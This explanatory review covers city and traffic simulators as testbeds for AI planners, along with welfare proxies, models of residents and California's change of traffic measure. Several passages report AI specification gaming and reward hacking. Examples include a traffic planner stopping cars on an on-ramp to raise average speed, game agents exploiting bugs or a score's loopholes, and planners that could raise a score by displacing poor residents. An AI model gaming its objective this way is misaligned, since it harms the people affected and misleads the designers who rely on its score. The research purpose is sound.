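# City and traffic simulations as testbeds for AI planners that optimize welfare proxies

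## City simulators, AI planners and welfare proxies

A city simulator is a computer program that imitates part of a city, such as its traffic, land use or finances. Engineers and urban planners use simulators to test decisions before carrying them out. AI researchers also use them to train and test AI planners, which are systems that choose actions for the simulated city, such as how long a traffic light stays green or how a district is zoned. The AI planner's task is to maximize a welfare proxy, a number that stands in for how well the residents fare.

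A welfare proxy can rise while residents do worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had a planner control self-driving cars where an on-ramp joins a highway, and rewarded it for the average speed of traffic. Larger versions of the planner stopped their cars on the ramp so that highway traffic didn't have to slow down for them. This raised the average speed but also increased the average commute time.

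### What a simulator computes

At each step, a simulator stores the current state of the city and applies a set of rules to produce the next state. The planner can act at some point during the step. The three families of simulators are microscopic traffic simulators, land-use and zoning models, and city-building games.

A microscopic traffic simulator, such as SUMO or CityFlow, moves each vehicle separately according to driving rules. Pan and colleagues simulated a highway with Flow, an extension of SUMO, and each step works roughly as follows. The program looks up every car's position and speed. For each car with a simulated human driver, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model supplies an acceleration. These drivers go as fast as they can and tend to brake when they get too close to the car in front. For each self-driving car, the program gives the planner the position and speed of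 that car and of the cars immediately ahead and behind, and the planner returns an acceleration. The program then updates every car's speed and position. If a step lasts one second, a car that is doing 20 metres per second and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared will move about 20 metres and be doing 21 metres per second at the next step. An hour of traffic takes 3,600 such steps.

Land-use and zoning models usually cover years. The city is a map of parcels or grid cells, each with a use and perhaps a price and a count of households or jobs. The planner changes what the rules allow on some parcels, and the program calculates where households and firms go next. In some of this work no time passes, and each step adds one item to the map. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner by Zheng and colleagues that adds facilities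 and roads to a community's layout one by one, aiming for access to services, ecological quality and traffic flow.

City-building games such as SimCity let a player zone land, lay roads and set taxes while the game updates the population, pollution and treasury. Their designers wrote the rules for play and did not have to match a real city. But the games include a score, and they run quickly with little computing power.

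Depending on the family of simulators, a resident is a vehicle with a driving formula, a household with an address, or one unit in a population counter. None of the programs tracks welfare itself, so any proxy for it has to come from quantities they do track.

### How a planner chooses

Cities used software to make decisions long before that software could learn from experience. Han and colleagues begin their history with the rule-based systems of the early 1980s. These include SCOOT and SCATS, which cities around the world have installed to adjust traffic signals by preset rules in response to road sensor data. Planners that learn by trial and error became more common after about 2015, and language models came into use after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

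Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A planner might use it to control a traffic light where two streets cross. The *state* is the situation the planner responds to, such as the number of cars waiting on each street and which street has green. The *action* is to keep the light as it is or switch it. The *reward* is a number the planner receives after every step. If the designer sets it to minus the number of waiting cars, then eight cars on one street and three on the other give a reward of −11. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the planner uses to pick an action in each state.

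Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a run. The usual total counts later rewards a little less than early ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. The later terms matter because switching a light makes the queues grow for a few seconds, while it is amber and nobody moves, and the gain comes only when the longer queue clears. A planner that maximized r₁ alone would have no reason to switch.

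At the start of training, the network picks its actions roughly at random. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with better-than-expected total rewards become more likely. This takes many runs, and the network performs badly in most of the early ones, which is a good reason to train it in a simulator rather than at a real junction. Nothing in the procedure refers to the interests of the people in the vehicles, so if the reward counts vehicles, a bus with forty passengers counts the same as a car with one person in it.

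A language-model planner works from a text description of the simulation's current state. A program writes the description, for instance that twelve cars are waiting on the northern approach and two on the eastern, and adds the available signal phases and an instruction such as "keep waiting times short". The model generates some reasoning and a decision, and other software extracts the decision and passes it to the simulator. Han and colleagues list LLMLight, CoLLMLight and LA-Light as systems that choose signal phases from descriptions of current traffic. They also list PlanGPT, which searches local databases to help draft policy and evaluate zoning. They consider language models more adaptable than reinforcement-learning planners, which often do poorly in situations they weren't trained on.

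Some language-model planners have had no training on traffic or zoning, so the prompt has to describe the whole task. Others are trained further, either on examples of good decisions or on rewards from the simulator. A model without this training can't have learned by trial and error that blocking a ramp raises its score, but it may still find a loophole in its instructions by reasoning about them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this behaviour "deployment-time specification gaming", distinguishes it from exploits that a model learns while training on a faulty reward, and measures it in eight settings, five of which don't involve coding. The two are connected, since a habit of exploiting loopholes may often come from earlier reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a planner may game a traffic score even if it was never trained on traffic.

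### Proxy, target and gaming

A planner's *welfare proxy* is the number it has to maximize as a stand-in for how well residents fare. The *target measure*, which many papers call the true reward, is the outcome the designers care about. They keep it out of training and use it to judge the planner. In the highway case, the target measure combined short commutes with gentle acceleration, and the proxy replaced commute time with average speed.

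Pan and colleagues explain that designers train on a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimize than the true target. For example, a recommender system ought to serve its users' well-being, but engineers can't measure that directly, so they count clicks and hours of watching. Likewise, in a real city, average speed past a few sensors is far easier to measure than everyone's door-to-door journey time. A simulator can measure both, and much of its value as a testbed is that researchers can train on the proxy and see what happens to the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, makes it a working rule for every such project to log the real task metrics separately from the training reward.

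The target measure is also a proxy for welfare, though a better one. A short commute is only one part of a tolerable life, and a planner could shorten commutes while harming residents in ways that nobody thought to record.

*Specification gaming*, which many papers call reward hacking, means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Skalse and colleagues (2022) give a formal definition, under which a reward function is hackable if optimizing it can lower the true reward. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most reward functions in practical use are hackable to some degree by that definition. This means that exploits are possible, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular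 planner finds one.

Odd behaviour alone doesn't prove gaming. Ramp meters on real highways also hold cars back, releasing them a few at a time to keep the main road flowing, and this can shorten journeys overall. The highway case counts as gaming because the average commute got longer. Krakovna and colleagues place ingenious and undesirable solutions on a single spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell them apart. In practice, telling them apart requires the target measure, so a test without one can hardly show that a planner's odd behaviour is gaming.

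### A flawed score or a flawed world

A planner that stops cars on a ramp breaks none of the simulator's rules, and the simulator works as intended, so the fault is in the score. In other cases the score is reasonable and the planner exploits a fault in the simulated world. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, uses this distinction to sort its cases of reward hacking.

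A benchmark made up of battles in the computer game StarCraft II had problems with both its reward and its boundary. Its designers rewarded teams of AI-controlled units for damaging the enemy, including its shields, which some enemy units can regrow. The teams learned to let the shields recover and shoot them down repeatedly, even when they could have finished the enemy off, a problem that calls for a different reward. In other early experiments, without that detailed reward, the teams ran out of the area in which the benchmark controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought rather well, so the boundary needs repair.

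Dharna and colleagues say the line between flawed scores and flaws in the simulated world is fuzzy, since the score and the world together define the task. They write that the escape would have counted as a flawed score if the designers had fixed it with a penalty. The distinction is still useful for traffic, because a flawed score would do the same damage on a real highway as on a simulated one, while a trick that relies on a simulator bug would no longer work. For example, if a bug deleted stuck cars, a planner could learn to raise its score by getting cars stuck, but in a real city those cars would stay on the road.

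Simulator bugs can be relevant to real cities. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the bug matters less than the false assumption behind it. The designers of a real traffic system might assume, without stating it, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a capable enough planner could find one.

### City cases in the published collections

That argument rests on a hypothetical, and the published collections of real cases contain no city example. The August 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues has 26 anecdotes, most told first-hand by the researchers involved. They cover subjects including video games, board games, simulated robots, language models, a fusion reactor and quantum optics. None involves traffic, land use or a city-building game.

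Victoria Krakovna's public list of specification-gaming examples is older and longer, with around 60 entries by April 2020. A copy with entries up to 2021, *Specification Gaming Examples*, contains no city or traffic case, and neither does a later copy with about 70 entries up to 2023, titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*. The closest entries are a simulated bicycle that circled its goal without reaching it, an image model that hid data in the street maps it drew from aerial photographs, and strategy-game programs that evolved ways to crash the game because losing put them at risk of deletion. The 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues describes another hypothetical traffic failure, in which a navigation system makes its users easier to satisfy by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

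This absence is weak evidence that AI city planners rarely game their scores, because both collections include only failures that somebody noticed and reported. A boat going in circles is obvious on video, but a misleading average in a traffic study is hard to tell from an accurate one. Dharna and colleagues also focus on behaviour that surprised researchers studying something else, and mostly leave out staged demonstrations. The highway merge would not qualify, because it was designed to produce reward hacking.

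### Constructed and incidental failures

A *constructed failure* is gaming that appears after researchers deliberately supply a flawed proxy to study the effects. Pan and colleagues wrote nine such proxies for four simulated settings, including traffic. These experiments can show what a planner does with a flaw and under what conditions, but not how often designers who are trying to write an accurate proxy leave similar flaws in it.

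An *incidental failure* is a flaw in a proxy or measurement that turns up in work not meant to study gaming. Incidental failures are better evidence than failures from work on gaming that such flaws occur in ordinary practice, although the evidence includes only those that someone noticed and reported. Sometimes researchers were merely misled by a faulty number, and no planner exploited it.

Both can appear in one paper. Pan and colleagues also trained planners on the Atari game Riverraid, with an altered score that rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some of the planners found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, so they earned a high score for doing nothing. The researchers had altered the score deliberately, but they hadn't known about the bug.

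### The steps of a test

Researchers running such a test must first choose the simulator and its model of how residents behave, because the proxy can only use what the simulator tracks. They then choose the proxy and a target measure to hold back from training. Finally, they run the planner, preferably in weaker and stronger versions, since the smaller planners in the highway simulation merged normally.

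The measurements need to be checked separately, because an average over completed trips improves if the worst trips never end. The checks depend on the task, since signal timing, zoning and city-building games each have their usual scores. For a language-model planner, the wording of its instructions also needs checking. The next step is to choose methods for detecting and limiting gaming of these scores. The last step, and the hardest, is judging how far a result from a simulated city applies to an AI system that makes decisions about real people.

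## Choosing a simulator and a model of its residents

A tester first has to decide what the simulated residents can do when the planner changes their city. If a road gets faster, real people may drive more often, stop taking the bus or eventually move house. A simulator that leaves out one of these responses can't reveal a proxy failure that depends on it, however accurate it is otherwise. The options for modeling residents are drivers with fixed trips, residents who settle into an equilibrium, residents who learn, and language-model residents.

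### Drivers with fixed trips

A microscopic traffic simulator usually starts from a list of trips, each with an origin, a destination, a departure time and often a route. The simulated drivers decide only how hard to accelerate or brake. In the highway merge simulation they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000. The formula starts from the driver's maximum acceleration. It subtracts one amount that grows as the car approaches its preferred speed, and another that grows as the car gets too close to the one in front:

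acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its preferred speed, s the gap to the car in front and s\* the gap the driver wants. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in a safety time T, and an allowance for Δv, the speed at which it is approaching the car in front. The constant a is the maximum acceleration, and b is a comfortable braking rate.

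For example, a driver might prefer a speed of 30 metres per second, with s₀ at 2 metres, T at 1.5 seconds, and a and b both at 1.5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, 64 metres behind a car going equally fast, this driver wants a gap of only 32 metres and accelerates at about 0.8 metres per second squared. If the car in front is instead going 15 metres per second, the desired gap rises to about 65 metres and the driver brakes at about 0.4 metres per second squared.

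Such drivers are good enough for studying a few minutes of traffic, such as whether a merge jams. But the formula doesn't let a driver stay at home, leave earlier or take another road, so the cars that the planner holds on the ramp in the merge simulation have nowhere else to go. Real drivers would start cutting through side streets, and some of the harm would fall on people who live there.

Simulators with fixed trips also leave out *induced demand*, the extra travel that occurs when travel becomes quicker or cheaper. Suppose a planner retimes the signals on a road that carries 1,000 trips a day, and the journey falls from 30 minutes to 24. A fixed-trip simulator would show a saving of 6,000 minutes a day. In a real city, the quicker road might attract another 200 trips, and the added congestion might push the journey back up to 29 minutes, leaving the original travellers with a sixth of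 the saving. The new trips do benefit the people who make them. But if the new drivers used to take the bus, and the bus company responds by cutting services, travel can become slower for everyone. Over several years, households and firms also move to places that the road has made easier to reach. A planner that maximizes average speed could cause all of these effects, but a fixed-trip simulator would show only the initial time saving.

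### Residents who settle into an equilibrium

An equilibrium model lets residents revise their choices until no one can do better by changing only their own. In traffic, this is the Wardrop or user equilibrium, where no traveller can shorten their journey by switching routes. Land-use models extend the idea to homes and jobs. MASE-eLab's *agent-urban-planning*, an open-source library, has households choose where to live and work, adjusts rents and wages to match demand, and repeats both steps until prices and choices stop changing.

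Letting drivers choose their routes can reverse the verdict on a new road. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a link to a network can make every driver's journey longer. *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants* (2026) sets up the classical case with 40 drivers who travel from A to B. Suppose that there are two routes, and that each consists of a narrow road and a wide one:

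- The northern route takes the narrow road first, then the wide one.
- The southern route takes the wide road first, then the narrow one.
- A narrow road takes one minute for every car on it, and a wide road always takes 45 minutes.

The drivers split evenly, and everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A planner then adds a link between the two midpoints that takes no time to cross. A driver can now take the northern narrow road, cross over and finish on the southern narrow road. The first driver to try this needs only 20 + 21 = 41 minutes, so others follow. Even with all 40 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is still less than the 45 minutes on a wide road, so nobody has a reason to go back. Everyone's journey now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

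A simulator that reroutes only a few drivers would show each of them saving 24 minutes, and a proxy based on travel times over empty roads would also rise. The 15-minute loss appears only in a simulator that lets everyone respond. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026) reports that Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that the paradox is likely in a natural model of random networks.

Equilibrium models leave out the period before residents settle into a stable pattern. If a planner changes its rules every month, residents may never settle, and the score then describes a state the city never reaches. These models also miss effects on anything the modeller holds constant. If each district's productivity is a fixed input, for example, a planner can ruin a business district by scattering its firms, and the score won't reflect the lost productivity.

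### Residents who learn

Simulating residents who learn shows how they behave while they are still adjusting. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulated commuters who keep a running estimate of how good each route is, usually take the one with the best estimate, and occasionally try another at random. A learning rate sets how far each new trip shifts the estimate. The researchers gave groups from different starting points different rates, on the grounds that richer people tend to explore more.

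One of the networks Michailidis and colleagues simulated was a simplified Amsterdam metro. At equilibrium, opening the North–South line cuts the total cost of travel from 9,700 to 7,349 units and roughly halves the gap between commuters from the west and the east. They also found that when commuters learn at different rates, network expansions can raise both efficiency and inequality, because fast learners take the best new routes before the others adapt. Scoring a planner on equilibrium travel times would not capture this effect.

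In that study the network changed only when the researchers changed it. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021; a different Zheng from the one whose planner lays out communities) trained a planner and its population against each other. The city is a small grid where four or ten residents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the planner sets an income tax rate for each of seven brackets, and the program shares the revenue equally among the residents. The planner's inputs include incomes and market prices but not skills.

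Each resident learns to maximize a utility that rises with coins and falls with work:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the resident's stock of coins, and L is the labour they have done so far. The constant η, set at 0.23, makes each extra coin worth a little less than the one before. The planner maximizes one of two measures of welfare. The first is a weighted average of the residents' utilities, in which poorer residents count for more. The second is productivity, the sum of all incomes, multiplied by an equality index that runs from 0, when one resident owns everything, to 1, when all own the same.

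Training the planner and the residents together is unstable because each keeps changing the conditions under which the other learns. The researchers first trained the residents without taxes, then exposed them to largely random rates, and gradually let the planner optimize. As a check, they ran a one-step economy in which a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the optimal tax, and the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. On the grid, the planner beat Saez's formula on weighted utility by 8% with four residents and 2% with ten. On equality times productivity, it gained 12% with four residents and 8.6% with ten.

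High-earning residents learned to game the tax by shifting work between years so that more of their income fell into low-rate brackets. For example, if the tax is 50% on the first 160 coins of a year's income and 10% on anything above, a resident who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 160 in total, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 320 in the second pays 96. This works only if rates fall somewhere as income rises, as they did in the AI planner's own schedules. Zheng and colleagues saw no sign of it under a schedule modelled on US federal tax, whose rates only rise.

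Raising the second-highest tax rate also had an effect that was harder to foresee. Only the most skilled builder earned enough to pay that rate, but the two least skilled residents lost income too, because the builder bought less wood and stone from them. A simulation that held incomes constant would have missed both effects and overstated the planner's tax revenue.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) objects that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen welfare function and on residents having no responses outside the modelled actions. The residents on the grid can't emigrate, hide income or vote the planner out. Their utility depends only on coins and rest, so a policy that damaged anything else in their lives wouldn't lower the planner's score. Zheng and colleagues say their results aren't ready for use as real-world policy.

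### Language-model residents

A language-model resident is given a description of a person and a situation and returns a choice. It can react to events that no rule covers, such as a notice that a bridge will close. In simple settings its choices look sensible. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025) simulated 40 such commuters choosing between two routes on each of 20 days. All of them took the same road on the first day, and some then moved to the other until the two journey times were equal. An ordinary traffic model would have computed the same equilibrium at almost no cost. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) added language-model residents to Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation and found the same dynamics, but the simulation cost much more to run.

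Differences between models of residents are larger in harder situations. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Agent-Based Urban Mobility Simulations* (2026), 30% of 500 residents failed to reach their destinations when a road was blocked, but only about 10% failed when a language model with a memory of past trips helped them decide. A planner's score could therefore change by about 20 percentage points even if the planner stayed the same. The choice of language model also matters. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated an earlier route-choice experiment with a DeepSeek model and found hardly any of the reluctance to change routes that the original study had reported.

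These residents can also bring human biases into the welfare proxy. *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (2026) fitted a psychological model to the choices of 3,000 language-model travellers and found that each additional minute of delay bothered them less than the one before. With the fitted exponent of 0.64 for losses, one 20-minute delay is about 22% less bad than two 10-minute delays. A planner that minimized these travellers' total displeasure would have a reason to give further delays to people who were already late.

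Residents simulated with a language model express only the concerns that the model generates, which leaves out anything else people would feel. They may also share quirks, since one model usually simulates all of them, and a planner could learn to produce plans that the model rates highly but that harm the people it represents. The same risk applies to language models that only rate finished plans in the role of residents.

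### Checking simulated residents against real ones

MASE-eLab's library allows an unusually direct comparison because it runs one policy in one city with five models of the residents. The city is Berlin, divided into 96 zones, and the policy is a hypothetical express line with four stations. According to agent-urban-planning's *Shock analysis methodology*, the line shortens travel between only 164 of the 9,216 pairs of zones, by about six minutes on average. Three of the models use a utility formula with different kinds of random variation in taste. A fourth takes residents' preferences from a language model and then applies the formula. In the fifth, a language model makes the residents' choices directly.

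Average house prices rise by 0.04% in the four models that use the formula and by 0.16% in the full language-model version. Productivity rises by 3% in the language-model version, by 1.3% in the formula model with bell-curve variation in taste, and not at all in the other three. All five show a small welfare loss, which is nearly twice as large with language-model residents. According to MASE-eLab, the language model has captured firms' real tendency to become more productive when they cluster, which the formula rules out by holding productivity fixed. That may be right, but the line doesn't exist, so nobody can check the result against real data. The welfare figures also apply the first model's formula to everyone, so residents who want something different will tend to look worse off.

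Some of the residents' apparent preferences come from the tester. agent-urban-planning's *Full LLM hierarchical engine (V5)* describes a prompt that tells residents to give affordability at least as much weight as amenities. It also explains that the developers stopped asking for a top-five list of places to live because each reply left 91 of the 96 zones with no demand, and the market couldn't price them. Time and money are further obstacles. agent-urban-planning's *Berlin V1-V5 reproducibility* reports that a live run takes about ten hours and costs $30 to $50, and that a rerun will match only qualitatively. A planner that needed 1,000 runs to learn would take more than a year if the runs were consecutive.

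Other developers check their residents against data on how people live now. *CitySim* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) compares 1,000 language-model residents of Tokyo with a national time-use survey, hourly travel data and crowd densities from smartphones, and reports a close match. It also acknowledges that some of the data are private, that its residents favour famous places and so leave small streets too empty, and that one language model judged how human another's routines looked. A follow-up, *CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026), adjusts the residents' written instructions until the population's statistics match real ones. This improves the fit, but matching the statistics used for tuning is weak evidence of what residents would do under a new policy.

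Both projects also tested whether simulated residents could reproduce people's reported well-being, which is close to welfare itself. The residents answered a well-being questionnaire after three weeks of city life, and the researchers compared their answers with those of the real people they were modelled on. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CitySim scored 0.36 and CityReal 0.43, while a conventional statistical model trained on people's activities and locations scored 0.45. A planner that maximized the simulated answers would be relying on a rather weak measure of real well-being, and Bougie and colleagues warn against treating such residents as a substitute for real ones.

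Feng, Lu and colleagues (2025) set a less demanding standard for their simulator in *SimCity*. It models a city with language-model households and firms, a government and a central bank. It is unrelated to the game of the same name, on which the open-source Micropolis is based. The simulator reproduces textbook regularities, such as richer households spending a smaller share of their income on food. But language models were trained on text that includes economics textbooks, so this is weak evidence that the simulated residents would respond correctly to anything new. Feng and colleagues say that they haven't calibrated the simulation to real data and that it doesn't predict real outcomes.

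*GenWorld* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest of these populations, with 196,608 synthetic residents placed in the buildings of Higashihiroshima, Japan. Their ages, households and jobs fit the census well, partly because the method constrains them to match. Their commutes fit badly, with a median of 10.09 kilometres against 5.00 in mobile-phone data. To avoid about 19 million language-model calls per simulated day, the researchers collected the model's answers in advance and stored them in lookup tables. A resident who acts from a table can't react to a toll unless the table's conditions include tolls, so this simulator can have the same weakness as one with fixed trips, even though it looks far more sophisticated. Its traffic map also has no feedback from congestion. Li and colleagues leave calibrated forecasts of traffic, evacuation and policy to future work.

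A census or time-use survey describes a city as it stands, but a planner's job is to change it. It would be more useful to check whether a simulator can predict what residents did after a real road, toll or rail line opened, using only data from before the opening.

### Testing on many cities

Even with a good model of residents, a result from one city may depend on peculiarities of its map. The AI Economist's tax schedules changed when the researchers moved different residents to the resource-rich half of the grid, and Braess's link slows traffic only in networks with certain road layouts. Kasiński and Szufel (2026) write in *Creating Synthetic Road Networks Using Large Language Models* that simulations of this kind are prone to artefacts that are hard to trace, and they recommend testing a policy on a population of cities with similar structure. If a planner gains 10% in one city and loses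 2% in most of its near-copies, the gain probably came from a quirk of the first map.

Real cities are too few and too different for this, so researchers generate synthetic ones, for example by growing streets from rules or stitching together pieces of real maps. Kasiński and Szufel have a language model draft a road network and revise it after measuring how much it differs from a reference city's network. Their measure compares the lengths of road segments, so two networks can match on it even if their roads connect differently. Those connections determine whether Braess's paradox occurs, so a tester should also compare connections and journey times.

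Researchers should train the planner on some of these cities and keep others for the final test, and they should report the spread of results and the worst case along with the average. Adding more cities won't fix a fault that they all share. If trips are fixed on every map, for example, all the tests will miss induced demand, which is a reason to vary the residents too, as the Berlin comparison did. Synthetic maps also don't close the gap between simulated and real streets.

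### Matching the simulator to the question

| Residents | Questions they can answer | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers with fixed trips | Does a signal plan or merging rule handle today's traffic? | Induced demand and changes of route |
| Residents in equilibrium | Where do traffic, rents and jobs settle after a new road or zoning rule? | Harm during the adjustment, and effects on anything held constant |
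| Learning residents | How might people exploit a tax or toll, and who adapts first? | Responses outside their list of actions, and harm to things they don't value |
| Language-model residents | Which unforeseen reactions to a closure or announcement deserve a closer look? | The true size of a response, until someone checks it against a real change |

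## Turning residents' welfare into a number to optimize

Even a simulator with believable residents produces only raw quantities, such as journey times, rents and emissions. The tester still has to turn them into one number for the planner to maximize. That means deciding what to count, whose experience to include, what area and hours to cover, and how to add up the results.

### Three kinds of proxy error

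Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into misweighting, ontological errors and errors of scope. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right factors but gives them the wrong weights. Suppose a city wants to reduce journey times and hard stops, which waste fuel, and considers one stop as bad as one extra minute. A signal plan that gives a 20-minute journey with two stops scores 22, and one that gives an 18-minute journey with six stops scores 24, where lower is better. If the designer counts a stop as only a quarter of a minute, the scores become 20.5 and 19.5, and the planner picks the worse plan.

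An *ontological* error replaces the quantity that matters with a different one. Average speed and commute time both seem to describe congestion, and on a fixed trip a higher speed usually means a shorter commute. But a zoning planner can change the length of the trip. If it moves homes from 5 to 20 kilometres away from jobs along a fast road, people who drove for 10 minutes at 30 kilometres per hour may now drive for 20 minutes at 60, which doubles both their speed and their commute time.

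A proxy has an error of *scope* when it measures the right thing in only part of the city or for only part of the day. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a city can't afford to monitor every road, so it measures speed only on highways, and the planner pushes congestion onto local streets. Likewise, a planner scored only on the morning rush could hold cars back until the rush is over.

The categories overlap. In a simulated epidemic, one of Pan and colleagues' proxies ignored the political damage that restrictions can cause. They class this as ontological, but it could equally be a misweighting in which political damage has a weight of zero. The labels are still a useful checklist, because one kind of error calls for new weights, another for a new quantity and the third for wider measurement.

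### Adding up residents' welfare

Accurate figures for each resident can still lead to a bad score if the designer combines them badly. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ stand for how well each of n residents fares, for example their income after rent and travel. The simplest rules are the sum and the mean:

sum = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

mean = sum / n

Both treat an extra dollar as equally valuable whoever receives it. Other rules give priority to the worst off. A mild version adds up square roots, which grow more slowly as x rises, so a dollar counts for more when it goes to someone poor. An extreme version looks only at the worst-off resident:

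mild priority = √x₁ + √x₂ + … + √xₙ

extreme priority = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

Economists often call the extreme version Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are unjust unless they benefit the least advantaged.

A designer can also multiply output by an equality index, as in one of the AI Economist's two measures of welfare. If D is the total of the income gaps between every pair of residents, the formula is:

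equality × output = [1 − D / ((n − 1) × sum)] × sum = sum − D / (n − 1)

These rules can rank the same plans differently. Suppose a town has three households and a planner has to choose between two zoning plans. Plan A concentrates offices downtown and leaves the households with $20,000, $40,000 and $90,000 a year after rent and travel. Plan B spreads the offices out and leaves them with $30,000, $45,000 and $60,000. The scores, with incomes in thousands of dollars, are:

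| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 150 | 135 | A |
| Mean | 50 | 45 | A |
| Mild priority | 20.3 | 19.9 | A |
| Extreme priority | 20 | 30 | B |
| Equality × output | 80 | 105 | B |

Plan A still wins under mild priority, so a designer who wants to favour the poor also has to decide how strongly.

With three households, equality times output equals twice the lowest income plus the middle one, so the highest income doesn't count. Under plan A, the planner could cut the richest household's income from $90,000 to $45,000 and the score would still be 80. In a larger population, the weight on each resident's income falls steadily from 2 for the poorest to 0 for the richest.

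A planner can also raise its score by changing who lives in the city. If plan A also demolished the poorest household's home and that household left town, the mean would rise from 50 to 65 and the lowest income from 20 to 40, although nobody would be better off. A planner that maximizes the sum can instead raise it by packing in more residents, even if everyone becomes poorer. A tester can catch a planner that drives out poor households by continuing to count people who leave.

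### California's change of measure

California has replaced one proxy with another in real planning decisions, and official documents record the reasons. Under the California Environmental Quality Act, public agencies must study the environmental effects of proposed projects and reduce significant harm where feasible. To assess traffic, many agencies used *level of service*, which grades vehicle delay on a scale from A (free-flowing) to F (congested) at junctions and on stretches of road. It had been an explicit part of these reviews since at least the late 1990s.

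If a project pushed a junction past the local limit, the usual remedy was to shrink the project or add road space. The Governor's Office of Planning and Research, the state's planning agency, explained in *Preliminary Evaluation of Alternative Methods of Transportation Analysis* (2013) why this discouraged building in existing neighbourhoods. Junctions there were already close to the limit, so a little extra traffic could push them over. Homes on the edge of a city typically caused more driving, but their traffic had spread out by the time it reached the busy junctions.

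Suppose the limit is an average delay of 55 seconds. A downtown apartment block that adds 3 seconds at one junction where the delay is 53 would exceed the limit. A development outside the city that adds 1 second at each of 40 junctions where the delay is 50 would stay within it.

The remedies could make matters worse. Shrinking a central project could push homes to places where people have to drive further, and wider roads attracted more traffic and made streets slower and more dangerous to cross on foot. A bus or cycle lane counted as a harm if it slowed cars. The office also pointed out, citing Braess's paradox, that improving traffic flow at individual junctions can worsen congestion across the network.

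Level of service combined all three kinds of error. It used delay to drivers as a proxy for environmental harm, tended to reflect only the nearest junctions, and gave no separate weight to delay for people on foot or on buses. The failure was incidental, since the measure could do damage without anyone gaming it. The office argued mainly from the incentives the measure created and did not count how many projects it had distorted. Two studies, one in Southern California and one in Northern California, provide some outside support. Both are listed on the *CEQA* page of the office's successor, the Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation, and found that pursuing high grades worsened transport and reduced economic activity.

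In September 2013, Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 743, which required the planning office to find a replacement that would promote lower greenhouse gas emissions, more ways of getting around and a mix of land uses. The office considered several measures. Car trips were the easiest to count, but a 40-mile trip would count the same as a 2-mile one. Fuel use could become irrelevant as cars went electric. Hours spent in vehicles could be used to justify widening a road, which would save time at first but then fill up again.

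The office chose *vehicle miles travelled*, the distance people drive because of a project. Agencies had to use it from July 2020. Delay to drivers alone generally no longer counts as a significant environmental impact, but agencies must still study air quality, noise and safety, according to the statute's text on FindLaw.

For housing, the office's *Technical Advisory on Evaluating Transportation Impacts in CEQA* (2018) recommends a limit 15% below the existing average miles driven per resident. This is close to the 14.3% cut in overall driving per person that state air regulators considered consistent with California's climate targets. The advisory also advises agencies to count the full length of trips that cross a city boundary and to consider long-term effects. It warns that replacing cheap homes near a station with a smaller number of expensive ones may increase total driving, because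 the displaced residents may have to drive much more.

### Objections to vehicle miles travelled

Some critics objected that a regional average ignores differences between communities, and others that any limit based on an average brings only marginal improvement. The planning office made concessions to both in its *Revised Proposal on Updates to the CEQA Guidelines on Evaluating Transportation Impacts* (2016). It allowed averages for smaller regions outside central urban areas and set the limit 15% below average. But the first concession can weaken the second. The Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation warns in *SB 743 Frequently Asked Questions* that comparing a project with only part of a region may leave out the areas where people drive least, which makes the limit easier to meet. The law firm Coblentz Law writes that the measure has been difficult for many projects, especially outside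 areas with good public transport, and that a 2025 court ruling in a case against San Diego County added uncertainty.

Counting miles project by project can also penalize homes that reduce driving overall. Suppose the average resident of a region drives 20 miles a day, which puts the limit at 17. Someone who drives 30 miles a day from a distant suburb moves into a new building where residents drive 19. The building exceeds the limit, even though this person now drives 11 fewer miles a day. Whether total driving falls also depends on who moves into the old home. *Building More Homes Reduces Overall Driving* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes a report which concluded that more housing reduces driving overall, but that location matters. For shops, the 2018 advisory does recommend counting the change in total driving, because a new shop mostly redirects existing trips.

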